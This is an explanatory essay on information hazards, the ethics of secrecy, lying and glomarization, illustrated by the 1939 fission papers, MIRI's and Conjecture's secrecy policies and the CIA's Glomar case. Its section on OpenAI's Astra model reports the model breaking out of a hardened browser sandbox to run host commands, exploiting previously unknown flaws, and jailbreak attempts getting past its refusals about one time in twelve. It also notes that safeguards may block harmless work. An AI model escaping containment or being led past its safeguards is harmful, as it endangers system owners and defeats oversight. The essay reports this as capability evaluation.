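# Keeping dangerous knowledge secret and deceiving people about one's aims and beliefs

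## What an information hazard is and what counts as deception

Secrecy about dangerous knowledge means withholding true information because someone could use it to do harm. Armies keep weapons designs secret for this reason. Similarly, a researcher working on the risks of artificial intelligence who finds a quicker way to build powerful systems may decide not to publish it, and few of her colleagues will object. They agree much less about keeping their own views secret. Many have views on whether AI development should continue, how likely the technology is to end in disaster, and when AI of some stated capability will exist (estimates the field calls "timelines"). Whether they may hide or misstate these views is a separate question, and a good reason for keeping a dangerous design secret does not obviously answer it.

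Cases differ in what a person conceals and how they conceal it. They may conceal technical content (methods, code, data or results that would help someone build or do the dangerous thing) or their own aims and beliefs. They may do this by saying nothing, by telling a flat lie, or by something in between. The vocabulary for both differences comes from philosophy.

### Information hazards

The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "information hazard" in *Information Hazards* (2011), which catalogues the ways that knowledge can hurt people. He defined it as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or "enable some agent to cause harm". The definition excludes false information, because the ways it does damage are mostly obvious. It also excludes commands, such as a dictator's order to invade, even when their effects are terrible.

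A data hazard is specific information that creates a risk, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard is a general idea that is dangerous even without details. The idea of using a fission reaction to make a bomb may be all the guidance a well-prepared developer needs, and simply showing that such a bomb works makes others more likely to try to copy it. An attention hazard comes from drawing attention to an idea that is already public. Someone who wants to do harm must search among countless methods. If defenders talk mainly about viral attacks, they reveal that viruses are more promising than conventional explosives or chemical weapons.

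These hazards call for very different amounts of secrecy. A laboratory can lock up a long genetic sequence, but someone can pass on an idea in a single sentence, and an attention hazard can arise when someone merely emphasizes information that is already known. Concealment can also create the interest it is meant to prevent, since an adversary who notices the effort may infer that the idea is valuable. Bostrom's example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book by Peter Wright that became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it.

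People often use the term "information hazard" more loosely than Bostrom did. Convergence Analysis' *What are information hazards?* (2020) corrects two misunderstandings. The most important information hazards threaten other people, though some readers think the term means knowledge that harms whoever has it, as a spoiler ruins a film. Others forget that the term refers to a risk of harm, so a paper on a plausibly dangerous technology creates an information hazard even if the technology later turns out to be safe. In the discussion below the article, its author adds that information can carry a real risk of harm and still be worth sharing because its benefits are larger. Bostrom declined to weigh the harms of information against its benefits. Calling something an information hazard is therefore a reason to consider secrecy, but does not by itself justify it.

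The definition also doesn't specify whose loss counts. Bostrom thinks it may be good for the police to learn where a criminal is hiding, but he accepts that this is an information hazard from the criminal's point of view. Knowledge of people's plans can be hazardous too, as when a burglar knows when a family will be home. So the concept covers intentions as well as technical recipes. A campaigner whose opponents discover what she wants faces an information hazard in this broad sense.

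The forum post *My Mental Model of Infohazards* rejects secrecy even for recipes, a view its author calls very unusual in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Its first premise is that a secret shared by two living people will get out, and its second is that nothing can be all that dangerous once literally everyone knows how it works. The author concludes that a secret held by a few is "basically just a power play", and that its holders should publish it after a responsible disclosure process with the government. The second premise looks weak for Bostrom's pathogen, which would still be dangerous if everybody had its sequence. On the first, the author concedes that other people may care about the difference between a secret that lasts forever and one that lasts a long time. A defender who needs five years to prepare could still benefit greatly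 from a secret that eventually gets out.

### Lying, misleading and withholding

James Edwin Mahon reviews the competing definitions in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008, revised 2015). Philosophers don't agree on a single definition of lying. The most widely accepted one has four conditions: the speaker makes a statement, believes it to be false, addresses it to another person, and intends to deceive that person into believing it is true.

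The disbelief condition concerns what the speaker believes, not whether the statement is true. In Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall*, a prisoner tells his interrogators that a comrade is hiding in the cemetery. He believes this is false, but it happens to be true. On the standard definition he has lied, although he has not deceived them about where the man is. The same rule makes it possible to lie about a forecast. Whether someone who predicted human-level AI by 2030 was lying depends on what they believed when they spoke, not on what happens by 2030. Some philosophers define lying more broadly. Thomas Carson holds that a speaker can lie with a statement she thinks is only probably false, and Seana Shiffrin holds that people also lie when they assert something without qualification while having no view on whether it is true. On either account, a confident prediction from someone who privately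 has no idea would count as a lie.

Because a lie requires a statement, saying nothing is not normally a lie unless the silence works as a statement. In the California case *People v. Meza* (1987), a prospective juror kept his hand down in response to questions, and the court treated this as answering no and upheld the charge of perjury. Fallis likewise allows, in *Lying and omissions*, that silence can be a lie where listeners can construe it as a communication.

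Deception is traditionally defined as intentionally causing someone to have a false belief that one knows or believes to be false. A lie that no one believes is therefore still a lie, but it isn't deception. Deception also doesn't require a false statement, or any words at all. In Immanuel Kant's example, a person packs a bag as though leaving on holiday in order to catch a thief. Many philosophers also count it as deception to deliberately keep someone in a false belief they already had.

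Truthful sentences can do the same work. John asks Mary whether she has seen Valentino, her former boyfriend, this week. She replies that Valentino has been sick with mononucleosis for the past two weeks. That is true, and she went out with him the night before. Mary has told no lie, but she is trying to give John a false belief. Philosophers call a remark like hers a palter, or an attempt to mislead. Some use "mislead" for any causing of false beliefs, deliberate or accidental, but for questions about concealment the useful sense is the deliberate one, in which a speaker uses true statements to produce a false belief. (Whether that is any better than lying is a matter of dispute.)

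A person who withholds information keeps it from others without trying to create a false belief. Whether this counts as deception depends on whether deception requires a false belief or can include leaving someone ignorant. In a 1977 paper, "The Intent to Deceive", Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan defined deception very broadly. They separated positive deception, in which the victim gains or keeps a false belief, from negative deception, in which the victim loses a true belief or fails to gain one. Either can happen by commission, when the deceiver brings it about, or by omission, when the deceiver only allows it. Hiding part of the newspaper so that someone won't learn of a distant earthquake is negative deception by commission. Letting someone believe a report that your company's chief executive resigned for health reasons, when you know the firm forced him out for mismanaging funds,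 is positive deception by omission.

An obvious objection is that keeping people ignorant does not deceive them. Not knowing the capital of Estonia is different from thinking it is Riga. Chisholm and Feehan themselves noted that Augustine and Aquinas allowed a person to hide the truth by keeping it back, and did not call this deception. The objection seems right about negative deception, but it does not apply to the story about the chief executive, where the reader ends up with a false belief that the silent party could have prevented.

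Carson, quoted in Mahon's *Secrets vs. Lies* (2018), holds that withholding information can constitute deception where there is "a clear expectation, promise, and/or professional obligation" to provide it. A doctor normally has such an obligation to disclose a patient's test result, while a neighbour who happens to know the result does not. Mahon also distinguishes reticence from secrecy by whether the speaker believes the information is relevant to the exchange. Someone who chats with a stranger on an aeroplane without mentioning an inoperable tumour is merely reticent, since the tumour has no bearing on the conversation, but withholding the same fact from one's own child may be keeping a secret.

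In *The morality of deception*, Lycan argues that there is a "large and principled break" in the scale on which people commonly place all these acts. That scale runs from outright lies to a lack of transparency, with each step a little less deceptive and a little less wrong. He grants that silence can sometimes deceive. But if he is right about the break, a person cannot defend a lie by pointing out that it is only a few steps from a silence that everybody accepts.

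### Bok's asymmetry

In *Secrets* (1983), the moral philosopher Sissela Bok defines keeping a secret as intentionally blocking information, or evidence of it, from reaching someone. She holds that lying is wrong unless something excuses it, but she makes no such presumption against secrecy: "every lie stands in need of justification, all secrets do not."

Part of her reason is that people need some secrecy to live. In a passage reproduced in *Bok*, Lee's page of extracts from her work, she ties control over secrecy to identity, plans, action and property. Because she includes plans, her defence covers what people intend as well as what they know. But she also argues, according to the Kirkus Reviews reviewer, that secret practices protect some people's liberty while impairing that of others, and that they tend to spread and invite abuse. She offers no single test for deciding which secret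 practices are acceptable.

Mahon thinks Bok is too lenient about secrets. Suppose two friends at a conference are discussing how to spend a free afternoon, and one of them knows of a new gallery the other would love but doesn't mention it. If their positions were reversed, he would want to be told. By keeping quiet, he treats his friend as less deserving of the information than himself, only because the friend is someone else. Mahon concludes that every secret needs a justification, although a weaker one than a lie needs. He thinks this applies even to surprise parties, secret ballots and anonymous peer review, which all have good justifications that somebody must be able to give.

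Fallis, whose work Mahon discusses, takes an even harder line. He thinks leaving people ignorant on purpose arguably has the same ethical status as deceiving them, because both manipulate what people believe and, through that, what they do. Mahon answers that this makes the reticent airline passenger as guilty as the parent who hides a terminal illness from a child, which is hard to believe.

The disagreement between Bok and Mahon hardly matters for a pathogen genome, because anyone who withholds the sequence has an obvious justification. It matters much more when a person keeps quiet about her own opinions after someone has asked for them. Bok would have the questioner justify expecting an answer, whereas Mahon would have her justify her silence.

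### One researcher and three questioners

Suppose a researcher has found a shortcut that makes training AI systems faster, and she has not published it. She puts the chance that AI causes a catastrophe at 30%, expects human-level AI by 2030, and wants development stopped. The shortcut is technical content, her risk estimate and timeline are beliefs, and stopping development is an aim.

Three people question her: a funder deciding whether to pay for her work, a journalist who wants to tell readers what experts think, and a legislator who is drafting a law on AI and needs to know how urgent it is. To learn her aims and beliefs, they depend largely on what she chooses to tell them.

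Someone asked about dangerous knowledge can avoid giving a full answer in four ways. She can stay silent. She can refuse to confirm or deny, called glomarizing, which ideally means giving the same refusal whether or not she has anything to hide. She can disclose selectively, saying only true things but choosing them by a rule her listener does not know. Or she can say something false.

| Act | Technical content | Aims and beliefs |
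|---|---|---|
| Silence | The journalist emails to ask whether training could be made faster. She does not reply. | The legislator writes to ask when she expects human-level AI. She does not reply. |
| Refusal to confirm or deny | To the funder: "I never say whether I have unpublished methods, and I would tell you the same if I had none." | To the journalist: "I never say whether I want AI development stopped, whatever my view happens to be." |
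| Selective disclosure | To the journalist: "None of the methods I have published makes training faster." | To the legislator: "I think we will probably avoid a catastrophe." |
| Falsehood | To the funder: "I know of no way to make training faster." | To the legislator: "I don't expect human-level AI before 2060." |

Both answers in the row for selective disclosure are true. Her published methods do not include the shortcut, and a 30% chance of catastrophe leaves a 70% chance of avoiding one. Whether she is misleading her listener depends on what she intends the listener to conclude. The legislator could easily take "probably" to mean that she is not very worried, and if she chose the word for that purpose, she is misleading the legislator as Mary misled John.

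Whether silence counts as deception also depends on the setting. The journalist has no particular right to be told about her unpublished work. But if her grant agreement required her to report all results to the funder, leaving the shortcut out of a report could count as deception on Carson's test, even if everything in the report were true.

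## Withholding dangerous technical content

Most people in her field would defend a researcher who keeps a training shortcut to herself because she thinks it is dangerous. The harm she fears can happen only if someone uses the shortcut, and people who have never heard of it can't use it. Her silence also doesn't give anyone a false belief. A journalist who emails her and gets no reply knows no less than he did before, and he can ask someone else.

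People can still judge someone who withholds some dangerous methods, because she can be open about the withholding, her risk estimate and her aims. A funder who finds her too cautious can stop paying her, and a legislator who finds her aims extreme can discount her advice, without either of them seeing those methods. If she hid her aims, they would lose information they need to decide whether to trust her with a secret.

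This defence is weaker if other people will soon find the shortcut anyway. Nonlinear, an incubator for projects meant to benefit the long-term future, summarised the literature on information hazards for its own use. In one procedure from its notes, researchers ask how large an effect the information could have, and then how many others already know it or soon will. If many do or will, controlling what people do with the information, as laws against building nuclear weapons do, makes more sense than trying to keep it secret.

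### The fission papers of 1939 and 1940

In January 1939, months before the Second World War, physicists learned that a neutron can split a uranium nucleus. If each split, or fission, released two or more new neutrons, those could split further nuclei in a chain reaction, which might power a reactor or a bomb. In *Scientists with a secret* (1976), the historian Spencer Weart used private papers and interviews to reconstruct how a few physicists tried to keep the results out of print.

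Leo Szilard, an unemployed Hungarian refugee, had worried about chain reactions since 1933. When he suggested secrecy to Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, Fermi answered "Nuts!" Fermi doubted that a chain reaction would work and considered publication basic to scientific morality. By mid-March, their experiments had shown that fission releases about two neutrons, and German troops had invaded what was left of Czechoslovakia. After a long argument, Fermi went along with the majority and asked *Physical Review* to hold their papers.

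The plan needed other laboratories to join. Authors would send papers to journals as usual, so that the date of receipt would prove who made a discovery first, but the journals would not print them. Manuscripts would circulate only among cooperating laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark. Leading British physicists agreed to support the plan. Niels Bohr went along with it too, although he doubted that anyone could keep important results from military experts.

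Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris, which had already published the finding that fission releases neutrons, refused to join the pact. Its members later recalled that Joliot disliked secrecy on principle and that they expected somebody to break the pact, in which case they would lose credit and perhaps the money to develop nuclear power. They also doubted that papers passed around four countries would stay out of Germany and the Soviet Union. Smyth, in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes* (1945), the official American account, blames the refusal on one letter that *Physical Review* printed before all the Americans had joined. The French had so many other reasons that the plan would probably have struggled even if the letter had not appeared.

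The scheme to withhold fission results failed because one French laboratory refused to take part. In April the journal *Nature* printed the laboratory's estimate of three to four neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5). According to Weart, the publication led to officially supported research programmes in Britain, Germany and perhaps the Soviet Union.

The second attempt at secrecy went better. In the spring of 1940 Fermi and Herbert Anderson measured how many neutrons carbon absorbs and found that it absorbs almost none. This made it suitable for a reactor, which needs a material that slows neutrons without absorbing them. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him not to publish the number, but he withheld it after George Pegram, a senior colleague, also asked him to. Later that year German scientists measured the same quantity and got it wrong, so they gave up on carbon and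 turned to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen that they never had enough of. Weart suggests that publishing the American figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war. Nobody can know whether the Germans would have believed it, but this is one of the strongest cases that withholding a result mattered.

Szilard also persuaded Louis Turner of Princeton to delay a paper that, without Turner realising it, described the easiest route to a bomb. It predicted that uranium in a reactor would turn into a new fissionable element, later named plutonium. Szilard persuaded him partly by misleading him about who wanted the paper withheld. According to Weart, Szilard's reply to Turner implied that an official effort to withhold papers was under way. But all Szilard had got from a government committee that April was a suggestion that the scientists censor themselves.

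In June *Physical Review* printed a letter from two Berkeley physicists who had observed the first step of Turner's route without seeing its connection to fission. Scientists as far away as Britain protested. Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin then wrote to journal editors proposing that a committee of physicists read fission papers before publication. The committee approved the harmless ones and showed the others only to a limited number of researchers. Breit expected to publish the withheld papers eventually, with their original dates and an acknowledgement of their authors' public spirit. The arrangement was voluntary, and Smyth calls it very successful. The authors did get their credit. APS News (2024) reprints a March 1946 letter in which the editor of *Physical Review* forwarded 18 withheld letters and articles for publication.

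The committee kept the physics secret, but the lack of publications revealed that there was something to hide. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov searched the journals and found that nobody in Britain, the United States or Germany had published on fission for two years. According to the Linda Hall Library, he concluded that scientists there must be working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet programme.

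### MIRI's "nondisclosed-by-default" policy

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, studies how to make very capable AI safe. In November 2018 its executive director, Nate Soares, announced that MIRI would make most of its research "nondisclosed-by-default". Results would stay inside the institute unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific safety benefit. Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* called the policy the most extreme reaction yet to worries about open publishing in AI.

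The work was what MIRI calls deconfusion, which means becoming able to think about a subject without constantly talking nonsense. Soares gave five short reasons for keeping it private, and only two of them concern danger.

| MIRI's reason | What it concerns |
|---|---|
| MIRI is in a hurry to reduce the risk of human extinction and similar disasters. | Speed |
| Outsiders would gain little from half-confused ideas. | The low value of explaining |
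| Researchers find the important insights faster if they don't have to write for, or justify their intuitions to, a wide audience. | Focus and the cost of explaining |
| Insights might help others build more capable AI, and researchers think more freely when they needn't worry about that. | Hazard and focus |
| Even when such a fear proves silly, it is better to examine it before publication than before telling a colleague. | Hazard and speed |

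Any start-up could give the first three reasons, and Soares compares the policy to founders who work in "stealth mode". The last two involve a hazard, but they also concern how well researchers work. He reports that MIRI's researchers had been flinching away from ideas whose consequences they hadn't checked, and that they thought more freely at closed retreats where everyone knew nothing would get out.

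Soares uses two analogies from mathematics to explain the hazard of publishing. Interval arithmetic replaces each number in a calculation with a lower and an upper bound, so that the user knows how large the error can be. It makes computers more trustworthy without making them faster. If MIRI's insights were like this, it should share them as widely as possible. A programmer can build an image classifier without thinking much about probability theory, but the theory was central to how people discovered machine learning. If MIRI's insights were like that, publishing them could lead to more powerful AI years later, along paths that nobody could predict. Since MIRI couldn't tell which kind it had, Soares favoured long delays before publishing.

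The case for this is weaker than the case for withholding the carbon measurement. Szilard could say exactly what a German physicist would do with that number, whereas Soares could only say that he couldn't rule out a dangerous use. Soares also conceded that the danger is smaller if artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most of what people can do) is close, because new theory would have little time to influence it. The policy therefore relies heavily on its other reasons, which are about running a research institute well. Those may be good reasons, but they don't show that the unpublished ideas are dangerous.

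Jack Clark, then policy director at OpenAI, told Axios that the policy was useful if only because it would produce data about the consequences. The results were hard to interpret. In MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the non-public research he had been most excited about had "largely failed". He didn't know whether the cause was poor execution, the difficulty of the subject or flaws in the underlying theory. The failure isn't evidence that secrecy was a mistake, since the problem may have been too hard. But outsiders who hadn't seen the work couldn't help him work out why it had failed. Most of MIRI's other research also stayed private, and the institute warned that the work it did publish was unrepresentative.

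Meanwhile, MIRI was open about its beliefs. The 2018 announcement calls AGI a likely cause of existential catastrophe. In a 2024 strategy update, MIRI said it wanted an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than humans. It also published a poll of most of its researchers, whose median estimate was that AGI was nine years away. Anyone who thought these views absurd could say so, and could decline to fund research they weren't allowed to read.

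### Conjecture's levels and its arithmetic

MIRI described a default, while Conjecture's *Internal Infohazard Policy* contains detailed rules. Conjecture, an AI alignment start-up, published the policy in July 2022, partly so that others could hold the company to it.

Conjecture classifies every project as secret, private or public. Only named individuals may know about a secret project, while private projects are open to named groups, such as the staff of Conjecture and of another alignment organisation. Anyone may know about a public project. Each secret or private project has an access document that lists who knows about it and which facts they may share more widely. Connor Leahy, who led the company, acts as coordinator and has access to everything. The penalty for deliberate leaking is dismissal, including for senior leaders.

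The rules make secrecy easy to start and hard to end. Anyone can ask to begin a project as a secret, and Leahy has to justify a refusal. To move a project from secret to private, every member and the coordinator must agree. To publish it, every member must agree and so must a strong majority of trusted outsiders. (When the policy appeared, Conjecture was still recruiting these outsiders; it had in mind well-known alignment researchers such as Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano.)

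The policy covers only information that could speed up the development of AGI, such as code or a technique that trains networks faster. It explicitly excludes "PR hazards" and "reputational hazards". Without that exclusion, a company could treat any embarrassing fact about itself as dangerous knowledge. The policy also covers the company's interest in using a published technique, which is closer to an intention than to technical content. But it does not let staff hide that they are keeping secrets if someone asks directly.

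Conjecture justifies its access lists by calculating how likely a group is to keep a secret. If each person keeps it with probability *p*, independently of the others, then the chance that all *n* people keep it is *p*ⁿ. For 30 people who are each 99% reliable, this is 0.99³⁰, or about 74%. The company gives figures only for 30 people, but the same formula can be used to calculate how much a shorter list helps.

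| Each person's reliability | 2 people | 10 people | 30 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 98% | 90% | 74% |
| 95% | 90% | 60% | 21% |
| 90% | 81% | 35% | 4% |

Conjecture concludes that secrets will leak if everyone in the company knows them, which follows from the lower two rows of the table. If each person is 99% reliable, a secret known to 30 people stays secret about three times in four. Raising that to 95% would require each person to be about 99.8% reliable. The table also shows that two fairly careful people have a good chance of keeping a secret, at least for a while, contrary to the forum post that rejected secrecy even for recipes, which claimed that a secret shared by two living people will get out.

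The chance of keeping a secret falls over time. If each person is 99% reliable over a single year, the chance that 30 people keep a secret for five years is 0.99¹⁵⁰, or about 22%. One unreliable person also lowers the chance sharply. If 29 people are 99% reliable and one is 50% reliable, the group's chance falls from 74% to 37%. But leaks probably aren't independent. Colleagues share training, habits and loyalties, so if some are careful, the others are likely to be careful too. That makes the chance that nobody leaks higher than simple multiplication suggests. Conjecture's percentages are illustrative and not based on measurements, but they do support choosing a few people carefully over trusting a large group.

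### GPT-6 Astra

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in OpenAI's safety framework. The company had reached this conclusion only the night before, and said it was sharing this to be transparent with the public and security specialists.

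A model is Critical if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected real-world systems and build working attacks on them without human help. It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a broad goal. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that Astra met this threshold, the company's first model to do so. Astra had broken out of a hardened browser's protections and run commands on the computer underneath. During one test it had also found and used two previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI was reporting to the software's maintainers.

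OpenAI published Astra's rating and described the evidence, but it did not publish the attacks. It released the model two days later. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) called Astra the most capable model the company had ever broadly deployed. Only a small group of testers got the advanced cyber capabilities at first. A legislator could therefore learn how dangerous OpenAI thought Astra was without learning how to break into a browser.

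Even this much disclosure is somewhat risky. When a company announces that a model can do such things, competitors and attackers learn that they are possible. Bostrom makes the same point about showing that a fission bomb works. OpenAI may have found the announcement easier to make because it also advertised a powerful product, whereas other companies' risk estimates might only frighten customers away.

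Restricting a capability is also less secure than locking away a paper, because the capability remains inside a product that the public can use. When OpenAI tested attempts to trick Astra into helping with forbidden cyber tasks, the model refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Roughly one attempt in twelve got past this layer, although there are further layers of monitoring. OpenAI warned that its safeguards might also stop legitimate users from completing harmless tasks, including some unrelated to cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

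### What secrecy costs

MIRI listed the drawbacks of its policy in advance. It expected to find it harder to recruit and assess researchers, get outside feedback, and show donors that its work deserved support. It also expected to be less able to speed up other people's research and to have to put effort into keeping things private. Soares called these drawbacks substantial and expected MIRI to face most of them in full. They are worst for people without a reputation. Szilard had noticed this in 1939, when he suggested extra pay for young physicists who gave up publications they needed for their careers.

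Secret projects also lose the outsiders who would have pointed out their mistakes, according to an essay that Nonlinear summarises. Internal disputes then tend to be decided by who pleases the right people, and leaders who never have to defend their decisions in public come to tolerate waste and delay. Because the benefits of secrecy are visible at once and the damage builds up slowly, it tends to last longer than it should. The essay recommends secrecy only as a rare, short-term measure. Corey Wood, who wrote Nonlinear's notes, points out that the essay gives no examples and asks why private companies, which also hide how they develop products, don't decay in the same way. His colleague Florian Dorner suggests that profit keeps them honest about whether their work succeeds. If he is right, the warning applies most strongly to a nonprofit doing theoretical research in secret, because it has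 neither customers nor outside readers to tell it that it has gone wrong.

Another problem arises when anyone who fears a hazard can block publication. The forum post *Don't Share Information Exfohazardous on Others' AI-Risk Models* comes close to recommending this. ("Exfohazard" means information that is harmless to know but dangerous once it spreads widely.) Alignment researchers disagree deeply about where the danger lies, and whoever is right probably looks wrong to most of the others. If each of them shares whatever seems harmless to him, the dangerous ideas will get out too, or researchers will stop talking to anyone outside their own circle. The post therefore proposes that people keep quiet about what others consider dangerous, even when they disagree, unless they already knew it or later discover it themselves.

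One reader objected that this gives strangers a veto. If Alice told him about her research and Bob, who has nothing to do with it, thought it dangerous, the reader might have to keep quiet because of Bob. The post's author replied that only the fears of the person who shared the idea count, so the decision is Alice's. This removes most of the problem but makes the rule much less novel, since it is then close to the ordinary duty to keep a confidence. Another suggestion was a time limit, so that someone who would have found the idea himself within a week would only have to stay silent for a week.

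Conjecture's rules give each member of a project a veto, since all of them must agree before it becomes public. The arithmetic that the company applied to leaks also applies here. If a project is harmless and each of ten members is 90% likely to see this, the chance that all ten approve its release is only about 35%. Discussion would raise that figure, because members can talk each other out of a mistaken fear, but one stubborn member could still keep a useful result private.

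Letting each person decide alone has the opposite fault, too little secrecy, because the least worried person then decides for everyone, as Joliot did in 1939. One reason to prefer too much secrecy, at least at first, is that people can publish a secret later but can't take back a publication. That argument gets weaker the longer a harmless result is withheld. Breit's committee avoided both extremes by having a few specialists read the doubtful papers and release the ones that could do no harm.

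## Refusing to confirm or deny

Breit's committee kept the fission papers out of print, but Flyorov noticed that they were missing. Anyone who meets a direct question with silence takes a similar risk, because people seldom stay silent when they have nothing to hide. Glomarizing, which means refusing to confirm or deny something whether or not it is true, is supposed to remove this clue, because the listener gets the same answer either way. The word comes from the Glomar Explorer, a ship the CIA used to raise a sunken Soviet submarine. The CIA had already lied about the ship's purpose.

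### The *Hughes Glomar Explorer*

In 1968 a Soviet submarine carrying three nuclear missiles sank northwest of Hawaii, in water more than three miles deep. The Soviet navy couldn't find it, but American intelligence did. The CIA decided to lift the wreck with a giant claw hanging from a ship, and needed an innocent explanation for the ship. According to the CIA's *The Exposing of Project AZORIAN*, the billionaire Howard Hughes provided one by claiming that the *Hughes Glomar Explorer* was his and would mine manganese nodules, lumps of ore on the seabed. In the summer of 1974 the ship worked over the wreck for more than a month, often with Soviet vessels watching. The submarine broke apart on the way up, and the crew recovered only a section.

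The cover story deceived many people besides the Soviets. The CIA funded research into whether deep-sea mining could be profitable and hosted workshops through proxies, according to Southern Fried Science's *The Glomar Explorer*. Governments were then negotiating the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, and deep-sea mining became a central issue in the talks although no such industry existed. American regulators later investigated whether someone had misled investors in the ship, according to Outside/In's *The Trojan Seahorse*.

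The cover story failed after thieves broke into a Hughes office and took a document linking him to the CIA. William Colby, the agency's director, persuaded many of the country's largest news organisations to hold their reports until somebody else broke the news, which the columnist Jack Anderson did on 18 March 1975.

President Gerald Ford met his advisers the next day. Unredacted (2012), the blog of the National Security Archive, describes the declassified record of the meeting. James Schlesinger, the defence secretary, wanted to confirm the story and take credit for an engineering marvel. Colby reminded them of 1960, when President Eisenhower accepted responsibility for a U-2 spy flight over the Soviet Union and a summit in Paris collapsed. "We should not put the Soviet Union under such pressure to respond," Colby said. Ford took his advice, and the administration neither confirmed nor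 denied the story.

Refusing to confirm or deny an operation can be useful even when everyone has guessed the answer. By late June the Soviets knew about the ship's mission and had sent a vessel to guard the wreck, but Colby's argument still applied. Brent Scowcroft, Ford's national security adviser, later explained why in a sworn statement, which the D.C. Circuit's *Military Audit Project v. William Casey* (1981) reproduces. He reasoned that governments know others spy on them and can live with it, but have to retaliate once a rival officially admits an operation.

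### What the court made the CIA explain

Harriet Ann Phillippi, a journalist, asked the CIA for its records of the effort to keep the press quiet. She used the Freedom of Information Act, which entitles people to government records unless an exemption applies. The agency replied that it could neither confirm nor deny that such records existed, because whether they existed was itself a secret. A district court accepted this response after reading two sealed statements that Phillippi's lawyers never saw.

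Phillippi appealed and won. In *Harriet Ann Phillippi v. Central Intelligence Agency* (1976), the federal appeals court in Washington objected that the lower court had gone straight to secret evidence, which nobody with an interest in disclosure could criticise. The CIA first had to explain its refusal publicly, "in as much detail as is possible". Phillippi could then challenge the explanation and seek evidence about how the agency had reached it. The judge could consider what the agency was unable to make public only after that, and only if necessary. One judge dissented, arguing that the CIA's own statute exempted it from this procedure. The court did not forbid refusals to confirm or deny, and Phillippi had not asked it to.

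(Some histories get this ruling backwards. Both Unredacted and Aid, Burr and Blanton (2010), in *Project Azorian*, write that the appeals court upheld the CIA's position.)

The court had good reason to want an explanation, because the government had already released a contract in a separate tax case that described operating the ship "under the guise" of a commercial mining project. The CIA was refusing to confirm its part in an operation while official papers showed that the public account of it had been false.

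In May 1977 the new Carter administration dropped the refusal and admitted that the CIA had 154 of the documents Phillippi wanted. It released 16 in full and 134 with deletions, and withheld the other four. She sued for the rest and lost in the D.C. Circuit's *Phillippi v. Cent. Intelligence Agency* (1981). The judges speculated that the submarine story might be a second cover story, kept in reserve in case the first failed. If the agency confirmed true stories and declined to comment on false ones, its adversaries could tell them apart, so it might do better to treat all stories alike. The court said that even if the agency had nothing left to hide, "that itself may be worth hiding".

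The CIA later said the submarine story was true, but the court's reasoning doesn't depend on that. The reasoning explains briefly and well why a refusal has to be consistent, but the court used it to protect the agency's ability to plant false stories. A policy of refusing to confirm or deny can spare an honest person from having to lie, but it can also keep others from checking a liar's claims.

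Agencies still give Glomar responses, in which they refuse to confirm or deny that records exist, as the D.C. Circuit (2024) noted in a case about CIA interrogation records. They may do so only when a Freedom of Information Act exemption covers the very fact that the records do or don't exist, according to the D.C. Circuit (2007).

### How much a refusal gives away

Suppose a listener thinks there is a probability *q* that someone has a secret. Anyone with a secret refuses to answer, and anyone without one refuses with probability *r*. Take 1,000 people and let *q* be 10%. A hundred have secrets, and all of them refuse. If *r* is 0.1, then 90 of the other 900 refuse as well. That makes 190 refusals, of which 100 conceal something, or about 53%. In general, the probability of a secret after a refusal is

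*q* / (*q* + *r*(1 − *q*)).

| How often people with no secret refuse (*r*) | Suspicion was 1% | Suspicion was 10% | Suspicion was 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never (0) | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| One time in ten (0.1) | 9% | 53% | 91% |
| Half the time (0.5) | 2% | 18% | 67% |
| Always (1) | 1% | 10% | 50% |

Only the bottom row gives the listener no new information. If a person refuses to answer only when she has something to hide, her refusal reveals that she is hiding something. LessWrong's *Consistent Glomarization* gives the example of a witness whom a lawyer asks about an affair. The witness refuses to say whether the couple slept together in New York or Chicago, but answers "No" when asked about Miami. Everyone in court then knows that the refusals meant yes.

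The effect of a refusal depends on the value of *r* that the listener assumes. Years of consistent refusal don't help if the person asking has never heard of the practice. *Glomarization FAQ* (2023) was posted partly to address this, so that its author could later prove that his policy predated whatever question he had just declined. He still expects people to become more suspicious when he refuses.

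Refusing at random fails if people can repeat the question. Suppose the researcher with the training shortcut always refuses to tell journalists whether she has unpublished methods, and that if she had none, she would toss a coin each time to decide whether to refuse. One refusal raises a 10% suspicion to 18%. If three journalists each get a refusal and compare notes, the probability that she has a secret rises to 47%, because with no unpublished methods she would refuse all three only one time in eight. After five refusals it is 78%. It would be better for her to toss the coin once and stick to the result.

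The formula also assumes that nobody with a secret lies. If half the people with secrets deny having one, then with *q* at 10% and *r* at 0.1, only 36% of those who refuse to answer have a secret. Refusing looks less suspicious because some people with secrets now deny them instead. But even honest denials become less convincing, because about 6% of the people who deny having a secret now have one, where before none did.

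### Yudkowsky's case against refusing everywhere

A navy can refuse every question about which submarines carry nuclear weapons, but Eliezer Yudkowsky argues in *Meta-Honesty* (2018) that nobody can do the same across ordinary life. Suppose he spent last night hiding a fugitive marijuana seller from federal agents, and a friend asks what he was doing. Refusing to say would give him away unless he also refused after every ordinary evening at home. Nearly every question touches on something he would want to conceal in some circumstances, so he would end up answering almost nothing. And if the federal agents asked, they wouldn't know about his policy or be impressed by it.

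He thinks refusing to confirm or deny works for narrow topics, such as what a submarine is carrying or who wrote an anonymous story. Listeners understand why someone would have a fixed policy about these, so an honest person should adopt one and has no excuse for lying.

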